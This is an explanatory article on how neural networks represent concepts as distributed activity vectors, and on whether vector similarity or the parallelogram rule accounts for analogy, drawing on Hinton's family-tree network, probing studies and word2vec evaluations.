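# How neural networks represent knowledge as distributed activity, and whether that activity implements analogies

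## Neurons, vectors and the meanings of analogy

An artificial neural network is a program made of many simple, connected computing units. Language models such as ChatGPT and Claude are networks of this kind. They can explain Ohm's law or finish an analogy about horses and donkeys, but their files contain only numbers, not a list of facts. Since the early 1980s, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton has studied how neural networks represent knowledge. He and others think that a network represents a concept as a pattern of activity over many units, and that analogies between concepts follow from similarities between those patterns. Their critics answer that analogy depends on structure, on who does what to whom, and that similarity between patterns does not provide that structure. The two sides disagree partly about facts and partly because "analogy" can mean at least three different things.

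### Units, weights and activity

Each unit holds one number at a time, its activity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* describes the standard arrangement, in which input units receive numbers from outside the network (the brightness of a pixel, say) and pass them to hidden units, which pass their own numbers on until the signal reaches the output units. Every connection has a weight, a positive or negative number that gives its strength. A receiving unit multiplies each incoming activity by the weight of the connection, adds up the products, and puts the sum through a simple function, for example one that returns zero below some threshold. Since all units do much the same calculation, a network that recognises faces differs from one that pronounces English mostly in its weights. These start at random values, and over many rounds the training program adjusts each one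 slightly in whatever direction brings the output closer to the desired output.

The activities of a group of units at one moment, written out as a list, form an activity vector.

After training, a network's weights normally stay fixed, and it uses the same weights for every input, while an activity vector lasts only as long as the network is processing the input that produced it. An ordinary computer keeps a stored item at an address whether or not anyone is using it, but in a network, as Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart wrote in their 1986 chapter *Distributed Representations*, patterns that are not active "do not exist anywhere". The connection strengths merely allow the network to produce them again.

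Some networks have a third kind of variable besides activities and weights. Ba, Hinton and colleagues (2016), in *Using Fast Weights to Attend to the Recent Past*, saw no good reason to limit networks to two. They added "fast weights", which change more slowly than activities but much faster than ordinary weights and hold temporary memories. Irie and Gershman (2025) review a family of such networks in *Fast weight programming and linear transformers*.

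### One unit per concept, or a pattern over many

The most obvious way to represent four concepts with four units is to give each concept its own unit. This is a local representation, popularly caricatured as a "grandmother neuron" that fires when you think of your grandmother. In a distributed representation, each concept is a pattern over many units, and each unit takes part in many concepts. The table shows both schemes with invented numbers.

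| Concept | Local: unit 1 | unit 2 | unit 3 | unit 4 | Distributed: unit 1 | unit 2 | unit 3 | unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| chimpanzee | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| gorilla | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| onion | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| garlic | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

In the distributed half, no single unit is enough to identify the concept. A 2 in unit 1, for example, fits either ape, because the two apes have the same values in units 1 and 2 and differ in units 3 and 4. Hinton and colleagues proposed an arrangement much like this, in which one part of a pattern marks the type (ape) and the rest distinguishes the instance. They also noted that a distributed pattern need not spread across the entire network. Different modules can handle different kinds of things, with distributed patterns inside each module.

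Training tends to produce distributed patterns even when no one designs them in. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, NETtalk, a 1987 network that learned to read English text aloud, developed two characteristic patterns across all its hidden units, one for consonants and one for vowels, rather than a single unit for each.

### Similarity as a number

The dot product compares two activity vectors by multiplying their matching entries and adding the results. For chimpanzee and gorilla, it is 2×2 + 2×2 + 1×0 + 0×1 = 8, and for chimpanzee and onion, it is 2×0 + 2×1 + 1×2 + 0×2 = 4.

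The dot product also grows with the lengths of the vectors, which is often unwanted, so researchers commonly divide it by the product of their lengths. A vector's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The result, called the cosine similarity, is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposites. Every distributed vector in the table has length 3, so chimpanzee and gorilla have a cosine of 8/9, about 0.89, as do onion and garlic. Either ape with either vegetable gives 4/9, about 0.44. In the local half, every pair of different concepts has a cosine of 0, so the vector for chimpanzee is no more similar to the one for gorilla than to the one for garlic.

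The sum that a unit computes from its inputs is itself a dot product of the incoming activity vector and the unit's weights. For example, a unit with weights 0.2, 0.2, 0.1 and 0 receives a total input of 0.9 when the chimpanzee pattern is active, 0.8 for the gorilla and 0.4 for either vegetable. Similar patterns have similar effects unless the weights happen to amplify the difference between them, and Hinton's case for storing knowledge in distributed form starts from that fact.

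### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. This account follows *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of such models.

The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up an embedding for each: a learned vector that stands for that token wherever it occurs. "Bank" starts with the same embedding in a sentence about rivers as in one about loans. From then on there is one running vector at each position in the text, and a stack of layers adds to it. Each layer does two things in turn:

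- vector after attention = old vector + output of the attention heads
- new vector = vector after attention + output of the feed-forward block

Each layer only adds to the running vector, called the residual stream, so the vector always equals the original embedding plus everything the layers have contributed so far. By the middle layers, the vector at "bank" can differ substantially between the river sentence and the loan sentence. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every possible next token.

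Attention heads move information between positions. Each head uses learned weights to compute three shorter vectors from the running vector at each position: a query, a key and a value. It takes the dot product of one position's query with the key at each position available to it, rescales these scores and turns them into shares that add up to 1. It then mixes the values in those proportions, multiplies the result by another set of weights and adds it to the running vector at the query's position. The feed-forward block works on each position separately. It expands the vector into a much wider layer of units, applies a nonlinear function and compresses the result again. Several studies connect these blocks with the recall of facts.

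Suppose a two-layer transformer is given the text A B C A B, where the pattern suggests that C comes next. A head in the first layer copies information about each token one position forward, so the vector at C now carries a trace of B. Because of that trace, the query at the second B matches the key at C in the second layer, and a head there copies C to the end of the text, where it becomes the prediction. The prediction requires both heads. They also work for tokens with unrelated meanings, so some of what a transformer does with vectors doesn't depend on similar concepts having similar effects.

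### Three things called analogy

Sometimes "analogy" means extending what one knows about one thing to a similar thing. In an example from Hinton and colleagues, someone who learns that chimpanzees like onions will probably raise their estimate that gorillas like onions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the general form: S resembles T in certain known respects, S has a further feature Q, so T has Q or something similar. The conclusion is never certain. It depends on whether the known likeness is relevant to Q, and nobody has formulated an acceptable general rule for judging relevance. The inference needs only a simple mechanism. With the distributed vectors in the table, a unit that responds to chimpanzees will usually respond to gorillas too, and no step of the calculation compares one relation with another.

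A proportional analogy has the form "A is to B as C is to D". Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, cites "horse is to donkey as wolf is to ____", from work in the 1970s that treated concepts as points in a mental space. People tended to choose "fox", because fox lies in the same position relative to wolf as donkey does relative to horse. The answer depends on the relation within each pair, so knowing that wolves resemble foxes, dogs and coyotes isn't enough to choose among them. This sense of analogy lends itself to geometry, and the parallelogram rule applies it directly to embeddings by computing B − A + C.

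The most demanding sense is structural alignment, which matches the parts of two whole situations by the roles they play. In the analogy between a plumbing system and an electric circuit, pressure difference corresponds to voltage difference, flow rate to current, and the pipe's constant to the wire's resistance. By Ohm's law, voltage difference equals current times resistance; by Poiseuille's law, for ideal fluids, pressure difference equals flow rate times a constant. The equations have the same form, although water does not look like electricity. Once the parts are matched, a person can carry facts from one situation to the other. Doubling the pressure difference doubles the flow, so doubling the voltage difference should double the current. Gentner and Smith (2012), in *Analogical Reasoning*, call the familiar situation the base and the other the target. They call a fact carried over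 in this way a candidate inference.

A conclusion suggested by shared formal properties still has to be checked. The philosopher Peter Achinstein pointed out that "has the same colour as", among swans, has the same formal properties as "is congruent with", among line segments. Swans of the same colour gather in groups, but it would be absurd to expect congruent line segments to do so.

These abilities are distinct even in people. Gentner reports an experiment by Trench and Minervino in which participants had to argue for a course of action by analogy, in scenarios that matched the plots of films they had seen, such as *Jurassic Park*. When the scenario also resembled the film on the surface, 70 percent recalled the film and used it, compared with 30 percent when only the underlying structure matched. Surface likeness strongly influences what people retrieve, and matching the roles is a further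 step. Likewise, showing that similar patterns have similar effects in a network is good evidence for analogy as extension, but it gives very little evidence about whether the network can match the parts of a circuit to those of a set of pipes.

### Reading activity and changing it

To find out what a network represents, researchers either read its activity or interfere with it.

Researchers usually read activity vectors with a probe, a simple classifier trained separately from the network to predict some property from the vectors. For the distributed vectors in the table, a probe with weights 1, 1, −1, −1 separates the apes from the vegetables perfectly, returning 3 for both apes and −3 for both vegetables. In representational similarity analysis, researchers instead measure how dissimilar the activity vectors are for every pair of items, enter the results in a square matrix, and compare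 that matrix with one from another network or from a brain. *Representational geometry* explains that researchers then don't have to decide which unit in one system corresponds to which unit in the other.

Neither method shows that the network uses what the researcher has found. Suppose the only unit downstream of those four has weights 1, −1, 1, −1. It returns 1 for chimpanzee and garlic and −1 for gorilla and onion. A probe can read the difference between apes and vegetables from the activity of the four units, but that difference does not affect the output.

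This happens in trained networks too. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentence pairs whose main verbs were all in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. A probe still recovered the tense of new sentences from one model's vectors with 82.8 percent accuracy, where guessing would give 50. When the same kind of model was trained on an equally large sample with mixed tenses, the probe's accuracy was 82.9 percent. Much of the information came from pretrained word embeddings. In a related comparison, starting with random embeddings instead cut the probe's accuracy on tense from about 82 percent to 61, which is still above chance.

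Similarity analysis can also mislead. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) discusses a network that learned to report two properties of its input, one easy to compute and one hard, and got both right on new inputs. The easy property accounted for over half of the variance in the activity just before the output, and the hard one for about 5 percent. Under similarity analysis, the network looked much like one that computed only the easy property and very unlike one that computed only the hard one. The opposite error is also possible. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) shows that representations that serve a network equally well can produce different matrices.

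Philosophers have a related worry about the word "represents". A map of Toronto carries information about the city's streets, and also about the ink available at the factory that printed it. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, holds that the map represents only the streets, because only that information guides the user's behaviour. On this account, an internal state represents something if it carries information about it, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour, and the state plays a causal part in that behaviour. A probe by itself tests only whether the state carries the information.

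Researchers test the rest by changing the activity and observing the output. Ablation removes part of the activity, such as the output of one attention head. Patching replaces activity in one run with activity from another. A researcher might save the vector at the last position of "The opposite of hot is", insert it at the same place while the model processes "A synonym of hot is", and measure how far the prediction moves from "warm" towards "cold". Steering adds a vector to the activity. For example, researchers can subtract a model's average activity on requests it answers from its average on requests it refuses. Adding the difference during later runs can make the model refuse more.

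Amnesic probing combines reading activity with changing it. A researcher trains a probe, then subtracts from each activity vector the part that lies along the probe's direction. For the chimpanzee pattern and the probe above, this changes (2, 2, 1, 0) to (1.25, 1.25, 1.75, 0.75), for which the probe returns 0. The downstream unit still returns 1, which correctly shows that it never used the distinction the probe detected.

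Neural networks often hold the same information in several places, so an output can survive an ablation even if the removed activity normally contributes to it. A steering vector can change behaviour by disturbing several properties at once, or through a mechanism the model does not normally use. Barez and colleagues report that when researchers isolate the set of components responsible for a behaviour, that set typically accounts for 60 to 80 percent of the variation in the behaviour.

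## The distributed view: knowledge in connection strengths

The distributed view began as a theory of memory. In their 1986 chapter, Hinton and colleagues argued that a network can store many memories in the same set of connections, instead of keeping each in its own place as a filing cabinet does. They also argued that such a network extends what it learns about one thing to similar things without any extra mechanism, and this claim connects the theory to analogy.

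### Recall as reconstruction

People can recall something from a partial description, such as "an intelligent actor who is also a politician", and often succeed even when part of the description is wrong. This is hard for a conventional computer, which retrieves an item by its address in memory. If the description may contain errors, a mismatch isn't enough to rule an item out, so the computer has to search everything it stores for the best fit.

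In the scheme Hinton and colleagues proposed, each item is a different activity pattern over the same group of units. A description switches on some of those units, which then excite or inhibit the rest until the pattern stops changing. Each unit stands for a small property of the item, called a "microfeature". Each connection acts as a weak rule of inference that if one microfeature is active, another probably should be too. A pattern is stable when it breaks these rules less than any neighbouring pattern. To store a new item, the learning procedure adjusts the connections until the item's pattern is stable.

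Storing a pattern changes a very large number of connections by a tiny amount each. The effects of these changes add up for that pattern because they all act in the same direction, but they mostly cancel for an unrelated pattern because some help and some hinder. Every connection therefore helps to store many patterns.

On this account, remembering and guessing are the same process. A pattern may be stable because the network was trained on it, or as a side effect of storing several other patterns. In the second case, the network "recalls" something that never happened. Hinton and colleagues counted this in favour of their theory, since human memory also mixes recall with plausible reconstruction.

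Hinton now makes the same argument about chatbots. "We don't store memories; we generate them," he said in a keynote reported in *Why the godfather of AI says skeptics are underestimating AI’s abilities* (Buntz, 2024). His example was John Dean, who testified in the Watergate scandal about Oval Office meetings that had not taken place, but was telling the truth as he remembered it. The parallel is suggestive but weak evidence about mechanism, because a system with quite different internals could also produce plausible falsehoods.

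The 1986 chapter also argues that distributed schemes add new concepts more efficiently. A local scheme needs a spare unit for every new concept, and that unit must already have the right connections. Among a million units, each connected at random to ten thousand others, the chance that even one is connected to all six units in a particular set is about one in a million. A distributed scheme needs no spare unit, because training can change the existing connections until a new pattern becomes stable. Training can also do this gradually, for instance by splitting one concept into two slightly different ones.

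Distributed patterns can be more precise, too. Suppose each unit responds to any point inside a circular zone, and the zones overlap. When a point moves across the edge of a zone, the set of active units changes. Larger zones produce more crossings, so the code can distinguish more positions. For *n* units with zones of radius *r* in *k* dimensions, the accuracy is proportional to *n* × *r*^(*k*−1). In six dimensions, doubling the radius makes the code 2⁵ = 32 times as accurate, although each unit alone specifies the position less precisely. The advantage disappears when many points crowd together, because every zone then contains several of them.

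### Chimpanzees and onions

This way of storing knowledge produces the inference from chimpanzees to gorillas. Hinton and colleagues made the argument in words, and a small invented network can illustrate it with numbers. The network has five input units, one for "ape" and one each for chimpanzee, gorilla, gibbon and orangutan. Each animal's pattern consists of the ape unit and that animal's own unit. A single output unit adds up the weights from the active units, and the total is the network's estimate of whether the animal likes onions. All weights start at zero. Training adjusts them in small steps until the output matches every fact, where 1 means the animal likes onions and 0 means it does not.

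First, the network learns that chimpanzees like onions. This fact doesn't indicate whether apes in general like onions or only chimpanzees do, so training raises both active weights equally, to 1/2 each. The chimpanzee now scores 1/2 + 1/2 = 1. The gorilla scores 1/2 + 0 = 1/2, although the network has had no information about gorillas.

Next, it learns that gibbons do not like onions. Every change to a species weight comes with an equal change to the ape weight, so the ape weight always equals the sum of the species weights. If the ape weight is *a*, the chimpanzee weight must be 1 − *a* and the gibbon weight −*a* to fit the facts. That gives *a* = (1 − *a*) − *a*, so *a* = 1/3. If orangutans don't like onions either, *a* = (1 − *a*) − *a* − *a*, so *a* = 1/4.

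| Facts learned | Ape | Chimpanzee | Gibbon | Orangutan | Gorilla's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzees like onions | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| The same, and gibbons do not | 1/3 | 2/3 | −1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| The same, and orangutans do not | 1/4 | 3/4 | −1/4 | −1/4 | 1/4 |
| Chimpanzees, gibbons and orangutans all like onions | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 3/4 |

The first three rows match what Hinton and colleagues expected of a person. The estimate for gorillas falls as liking onions comes to look like a quirk of chimpanzees, but it stays above its starting point. In the last row, liking onions has become mostly a property of apes. The ape weight of 1/4 in the third row is a small example of shared storage, because all three facts helped to set it.

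If a network has one unit per species and no unit for apes in general, the chimpanzee weight goes to 1 and the gorilla weight stays at 0, whatever the network learns about other apes. A local network can still generalize if its designer adds another process, such as spreading activation, in which an active unit partly activates the units for similar concepts. Hinton and colleagues conceded that such a system is hard to distinguish cleanly from a distributed one, because many units end up active in both. The distributed network has the advantage that the weight changes that store a fact also generalize it.

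More generally, in a network with one layer of weights, a training step on one item changes the output for any other item in proportion to the dot product of their patterns. The chimpanzee pattern has a dot product of 2 with itself and 1 with the gorilla pattern, so training on the first fact moves the gorilla's score half as far as the chimpanzee's. Chimpanzees could also share some units with the other apes and a different, overlapping set with pets. New facts about chimpanzees would then spread to both groups.

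"Chimpanzees like onions" also has two roles, the one that likes and the thing liked. If the patterns for chimpanzees and onions used the same units, the network could not hold both at once. Hinton and colleagues therefore gave each role its own group of units, so the role is local even though whatever fills it is distributed. They described distributed patterns as one way to implement symbolic schemes, and did not see themselves as abolishing structured representations.

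When knowledge spreads between unrelated items, instead of between similar ones like the apes, it does harm and researchers call it interference. A designer can prevent interference by giving all items patterns at right angles to one another, but then nothing learned about one ape would spread to another, and the gorilla's score would stay at 0. According to Hinton and colleagues, broad, overlapping codes are useful only if the right effect of an item is roughly the average of the right effects of its neighbours. The theory therefore needs an account of how a network comes to give similar patterns to items that should have similar effects.

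### The family trees

In the onion network, the designer put in the ape unit by hand. Many early demonstrations had the same weakness. Their networks generalized sensibly because the experimenter had chosen suitably similar patterns. In *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, Hinton (1986) set out to show that a network could learn such patterns.

Hinton used two family trees, one English and one Italian, with twelve people in each. The trees have the same structure, so every English person has an Italian counterpart. Christopher corresponds to Roberto, Colin to Alfonso, and Charlotte to Sophia. Twelve relations (father, mother, husband, wife, son, daughter, uncle, aunt, brother, sister, nephew and niece) give 104 facts across the two trees. The network received a person and a relation, such as Colin and "has aunt", and had to activate the unit for each person who was a correct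 answer. Colin has two aunts, so that fact has two correct answers.

The input was local, with 24 units for people and 12 for relations. Exactly one unit in each group was active at a time, so the input patterns for any two people were equally different. The 24 person units fed a group of 6 units, and the 12 relation units fed another 6. Those two groups fed a central layer of 12 units, which fed a layer of 6, which fed 24 output units, one for each person. The network therefore had to encode each person as six numbers before combining that person with a relation, and it had to learn what those numbers should stand for.

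Hinton trained it on 100 of the 104 facts by backpropagation. This procedure works backwards from the errors at the output and calculates, for every weight, how a small change would affect the total error. After each update he also shrank all the weights by 0.2 percent, a technique called weight decay, so that only weights that kept reducing the error stayed large. After 1,500 passes through the facts, the network got all 100 right, with activity above 0.8 for each correct person and below 0.2 for everyone else. (The number of passes is doubtful. In 1992, Hinton confirmed that the training times in the paper were probably wrong.)

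The weights into the six person units show what the network had learned to encode. Unit 1 mainly distinguished English people from Italians. Unit 2 encoded generation, with an intermediate level of activity for the middle one. Unit 6 encoded the branch of the family. The input specified none of these features. None of the six units encoded a person's sex, probably because the relation already determines the sex of the answer (an aunt is always female). In the separate group that encoded relations, one unit only predicted the sex of the answer.

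Most of the person units ignored nationality, so Colin and Alfonso had very similar patterns. They have no relatives in common, and their input units are as different as any two others. They are alike only in their positions in their family trees. The training task made position useful to encode, so similarity between patterns in this network was largely similarity of position. The critics' contrast between similarity and structure therefore largely does not apply here.

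Hinton tested the network on the four facts he had held back, and ran the entire procedure twice, starting from different random weights. The network got all four right in one run and three in the other. An answer counted as right if activity was above 0.5 for the correct person and below 0.5 for everyone else. In each of the four test cases he displayed, the network also slightly activated the correct person's counterpart in the other tree.

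Seven successes out of eight is far better than guessing among 24 people, but eight results are very little data. Even if they were independent, they would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 47 to more than 99 percent. The network had also seen 100 of the 104 facts, so each missing fact had plenty of support within its own tree, and we cannot tell from this test how much the other tree contributed.

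Melz tested that directly in *Developing Microfeatures by Analogy* (1992). He trained the same kind of network, using a faster variant of backpropagation, on the whole English tree and all but four of the 52 Italian facts. Without weight decay, the network learned every training fact but recovered none of the missing four. A plot of its internal patterns showed little symmetry between the two families, and the network seemed to have memorized each person separately. With weight decay, it recovered three of the four, in line with Hinton's result.

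Weight decay penalizes the sum of the squared weights, and sharing lowers that sum. In the onion network, for example, storing the first fact in two weights of 1/2 gives a sum of 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2, while storing it in a single weight of 1 gives a sum of 1. The onion network reaches the shared solution without a penalty because it has one layer and its weights start at zero. Melz's network had several layers and random starting weights, and it needed the penalty.

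Melz also tried supplying the correspondence from outside the network. A program called ACME, which matches two sets of explicit propositions, worked out which Italian corresponded to which English person. Melz then forced counterparts to share their weights into every person unit except the one that marked the family. This constraint alone recovered all four missing facts. Melz next withheld 13 of the Italian facts, and then 26, which was half the Italian tree. Weight decay and the imposed mapping each helped less as more facts went missing, but together they recovered nearly all of them in both cases. Melz concluded that high-level matching was useful to this kind of learning and might even be necessary.

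The best transfer came after a separate program had already found the analogy, which is a problem for the view that general-purpose learning is enough. Yet weight decay, which contains no information about families, raised the number of successes from none to three out of four. Melz also cautioned that a network may succeed without using the analogy. If it has learned that a sister is a woman of about the same age, it may work out that Sophia is Alfonso's sister without drawing on Charlotte and Colin. A transfer test can therefore show that a network isn't using the analogy, but not that it is.

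In later work on the family trees, Hinton and Alberto Paccanaro represented each person as a vector and each relation as a matrix that multiplies those vectors.

### From family trees to language models

Hinton now describes the family-tree network, which he dates to 1985, as a little language model and the ancestor of large language models. Given the first two terms of a three-term string, it predicted the third by turning each symbol into a vector and letting the vectors interact. It had fewer than a thousand weights. Buntz reports Hinton saying that he meant it as a theory of how people learn the meanings of words, not as a technology for handling language.

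Hinton credits the family-tree network with reconciling two theories of meaning. One holds that a word's meaning is a set of features: "lion" and "tiger" are close in meaning because both animals are large, carnivorous and feline. The other holds that a word's meaning lies in its relations to other words, which can be recorded as a network of propositions. Feature theories explain similarity well but, as he noted in 1986, explain little about structured reasoning. The family-tree network learns features from 100 relational facts. It can regenerate the facts from those features when they are needed, so it does not store them as a list.

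According to a summary in Stellar Moments' *Geoffrey Hinton* (2026), Hinton told this story again in his Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture at the University of Bristol in June 2025, and in Hobart in January 2026. He concludes that large language models understand what they process. Kalvapalle's *Geoffrey Hinton discusses promise and perils of AI at Toronto Tech Week* (2025) reports that he defended this claim at the event in mid-2025.

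The most careful statement of the view is *Deep Learning for AI* (Bengio, LeCun and Hinton, 2021), a lecture published after the three received the Turing Award. It contrasts two paradigms. In the logic-inspired paradigm, a symbol has no meaningful internal structure, and reasoning applies rules to expressions made of symbols. In the brain-inspired paradigm, a network converts symbols into activity vectors, which can be more or less alike. If the vectors for Tuesday and Thursday are very similar, they will have very similar effects on other vectors, so what the network learns about one day will carry over to the other. Bengio, LeCun and Hinton write that this suggests immediate, intuitive analogical reasoning is "our primary mode of reasoning", and that step-by-step logic developed much later.

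The first half of that argument is sound for the networks it describes, and the onion arithmetic is an example. The conclusion about people goes much further. The Tuesday and Thursday example illustrates analogy as extension, the least demanding of the three senses, and the lecture reports no experiment on human reasoning. The argument also depends on brains representing concepts as vectors of the same general kind. In 1986, Hinton warned that backpropagation was highly implausible as a model of learning in real neural networks, though he thought its success made more plausible methods worth looking for.

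In 2021, Bengio, LeCun and Hinton thought deep learning worked best on tasks that people find effortless, such as recognizing objects, and that its use for deliberate, multi-step reasoning had only begun. They did not expect scale alone to solve this. They wanted networks that could handle abstract variables, types and instances, as symbolic programs do, while still computing with vectors.

In the interview *Geoffrey Hinton on Artificial Intelligence*, Mounk asked Hinton why the logical approach to AI had failed. Hinton offered a choice between two absurd claims: that all dogs are female and all cats male, or that all dogs are male and all cats female. He said that most men in his culture immediately find the second less wrong, and that logic can't explain why. His explanation is that "cat" is a large set of active features that overlaps more with the features of "woman" than with those of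 "man", while "dog" overlaps more with "man". Pairwise similarity is enough to produce that answer, since a program could add the dog–man and cat–woman similarities, add the dog–woman and cat–man similarities, and choose the pairing with the larger total.

In On the Media's *Geoffrey Hinton on How Neural Networks Revolutionized AI* (January 2023), Hinton described asking ChatGPT to write about losing a sock in the dryer in the style of the Declaration of Independence. ChatGPT replied that all socks are endowed with certain inalienable rights by their manufacturer. Hinton argued that the model could do this because it had sensible vectors for socks, manufacturers, God and creation. But a manufacturer isn't much like God in general. The two correspond here because the manufacturer makes socks and God, in the Declaration, makes people. The model has to use that relation somehow to get from the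 vectors to the right word, and Hinton didn't explain how.

His best-known example has the same gap. In an interview for Sana's *Geoffrey Hinton*, he recalled asking GPT-4 why a compost heap is like an atom bomb. The model answered that the scales of energy and time differ greatly, but that a hotter heap produces heat faster, just as a bomb with more neutrons produces neutrons faster. Both are chain reactions. Hinton's explanation is that a model has to compress an enormous amount of information into its weights, and can do so more efficiently by encoding the structure that different things share. He expects models to have found many analogies people have never noticed, and sees this as a source of creativity.

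Compression is a serious hypothesis, and the family trees are a small example of it, since six units had to represent 24 people and the network coded the two families together. The compost heap is much weaker evidence because it is one answer to one question, and the comparison may already have appeared in the model's training text. Hinton also inferred the mechanism from the output without examining the model's activity.

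He applies the same picture to people. In the On the Media interview, he said that human nature is less like a deliberate reasoning machine than "a huge analogy machine" that reaches intuitive conclusions very quickly. In a conversation with Neil deGrasse Tyson, transcribed by The Singju Post, he said that people can't really reason until they are teenagers. These are his opinions about psychology, and neither the family-tree experiment nor a chatbot's behaviour tests them.

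### What the view predicts

The view makes predictions that researchers can check inside a network, the oldest of which concern damage. Hinton and colleagues trained a small network to link 20 three-letter words to meanings, where each meaning was a random set of active units among 30. The network had 20 units between the letters and the meanings, and each took part in representing many words. The trained network was right 99.9 percent of the time. Removing any one of the middle units typically made the network slightly less reliable on several words but did not eliminate any single word. In 10,000 tests with a unit missing, the network made 140 errors, and in 83 of them it produced exactly the meaning of a different word. Hinton and colleagues compared these errors to deep dyslexia, a condition in which a person with brain damage may look at PEACH and say "apricot".

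Hinton and colleagues then added noise to all the connections of the middle units, which cut accuracy from 99.3 to 64.3 percent, and retrained the network. It recovered much faster than it had originally learned. When they left a few words out of the retraining, errors on those words also fell substantially, even though words and meanings were paired at random, so the other words contained no information about them. All the weights help to encode the retrained words, so retraining tends to remove noise from all the weights. They called this spontaneous recovery a qualitative signature of distributed representation. It is stronger evidence than resistance to damage, because a local network with several spare copies of each unit would also survive losing one, but retraining it on some words would not improve its accuracy on the others.

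Generalization should also follow similarity closely. Training a network on a new fact about one item should change its answers most for items with the most similar activity vectors, and hardly at all for items whose vectors are at right angles to the first item's. In a network with one layer of weights, the dot product of the two vectors gives the exact size of the change. In a deep network, training also changes the vectors themselves, so the relation should be looser but still visible.

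The family trees suggest a sharper test for analogy in the stronger senses. Items that fill corresponding roles should have similar activity vectors even if they have nothing else in common, and the network should use that similarity to produce its answers. Suppose that while the family-tree network is processing "Colin has aunt", a researcher changes only the activity that marks Colin as English, so that it marks him as Italian. The output should change from Colin's aunts to Alfonso's. If compression produces shared patterns, they should also become more common when a network has fewer units or a stronger penalty on its weights, at least until it can no longer learn the facts.

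We would have reason to doubt this view if language models solved analogies even though the corresponding items had unrelated vectors, or if researchers could remove the similarity between those vectors without changing the answers. Correct answers alone can't show whether the view is right, because a model can also complete a pattern by copying. For example, two attention heads can together continue A B C A B with C by copying what followed B earlier.

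## The geometric view: a relation as a direction in space

In the family-tree network, "has aunt" was an input with its own pattern, separate from the patterns for people. The geometric view makes the stronger claim that a relation is already present in the vectors for the things it connects. If concepts are points in a space, the step from one point to another is a vector, with a direction and a length. Two pairs are analogous when the step is the same in both, and simple arithmetic can then complete a proportional analogy.

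### Rat, pig and goat

Rumelhart and Abrahamson proposed this idea in *A Model for Analogical Reasoning* (1973), long before word embeddings became common. They used a map of 30 mammals made by the psychologist Nancy Henley, who had asked people to rate how dissimilar each pair was. A scaling program turned the ratings into positions in three dimensions, which corresponded roughly to size, ferocity and humanness.

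To answer "rat is to pig as goat is to ____" on this map, a person repeats the step from rat to pig, starting from goat. If rat is A, pig is B and goat is C, the step ends at B − A + C, which Rumelhart and Abrahamson called the ideal point. An animal rarely sits exactly there, so the person should pick the nearest option. Of the four options, cow came first, followed by sheep, rabbit and chimpanzee. Like the step from rat to pig, the step from goat to cow leads to a much larger animal.

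Thirty-five students ranked the options for 30 problems of this kind. They ranked the animal nearest the ideal point first 70.9 percent of the time, compared with the 25 percent expected from guessing. Rumelhart and Abrahamson had chosen the animals at random, so most of the relations had no name and the students could hardly have known the answers as set phrases.

The theory also makes the stricter prediction that people will choose the same answers to problems with nearly the same ideal point, such as "gorilla is to deer as bear is to ____" and "beaver is to sheep as dog is to ____". Across 12 such pairs of problems, the answers were broadly similar but differed more than chance would explain. A few comparisons caused most of the discrepancy, but even without the two worst, a difference as large as the one that remained would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. The ideal point predicted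 the answers approximately, but something else about the problems also affected them.

In a third experiment, 25 students learned about invented animals only from analogies, such as "sheep is to cat as bof is to bear". Rumelhart and Abrahamson had placed the bof between the elephant and the camel on the map. When the students later rated how much a bof differed from each of the 30 real mammals, their ratings correlated at 0.95 with the distances on the map, and several students described it as the size of a camel. People can evidently use analogies to locate an unfamiliar concept, at least among mammals, where three dimensions capture most of what matters.

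### word2vec and the barred words

In 2013, Tomas Mikolov and colleagues at Google published word2vec, a program that learns an embedding for every word in a large body of text. In one version, a small network receives a word and learns to predict the words around it. Although the training includes no analogies, the embedding for "queen" minus "king" plus "man" lies very close to the one for "woman" (Peterson, Chen and Griffiths, 2020, *Parallelograms revisited*). Mikolov's team tested the embeddings on nine grammatical relations, such as apparent–apparently, and five others: two sets of capital–country pairs, country and currency, city and state, and male and female.

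The standard scoring procedure applies the parallelogram rule in four steps:

1. Look up the embeddings of A, B and C, and compute B − A + C.
2. Calculate the cosine similarity between the result and every word in the vocabulary. (Google's published embeddings cover three million words and phrases.)
3. Strike A, B and C off the list.
4. Take the word with the highest cosine, and count it as correct only if it is exactly the expected word.

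The main objection, which Tal Linzen raised in 2016, concerns the third step. The point B − A + C often lies closest to one of the three given words, so the expected answer often comes first only because the scoring excludes those words. *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy* (Liu, Marjieh and colleagues, 2026) summarizes this objection.

A made-up vocabulary of five words shows how this happens. The step from man to woman is (1, 0), which is short compared with the word vectors. Adding it to king gives a target of (4, 3).

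| Word | Vector | Cosine with target (4, 3) | Cosine with king |
|---|---|---|---|
| man | (0, 3) | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| woman | (1, 3) | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| king | (3, 3) | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| queen | (5, 2) | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| cabbage | (−3, 1) | −0.57 | −0.45 |

The answer is "king" without the bar and "queen" with it, even though the step from king to queen, (2, −1), points in a noticeably different direction from the step from man to woman. The last column shows that queen is also the nearest word to king, so a rule that ignored man and woman would give the same answer. Reversing the step, as in "woman is to man as king is to ____", moves the target to (2, 3), but the best word that remains after the bar is still "queen".

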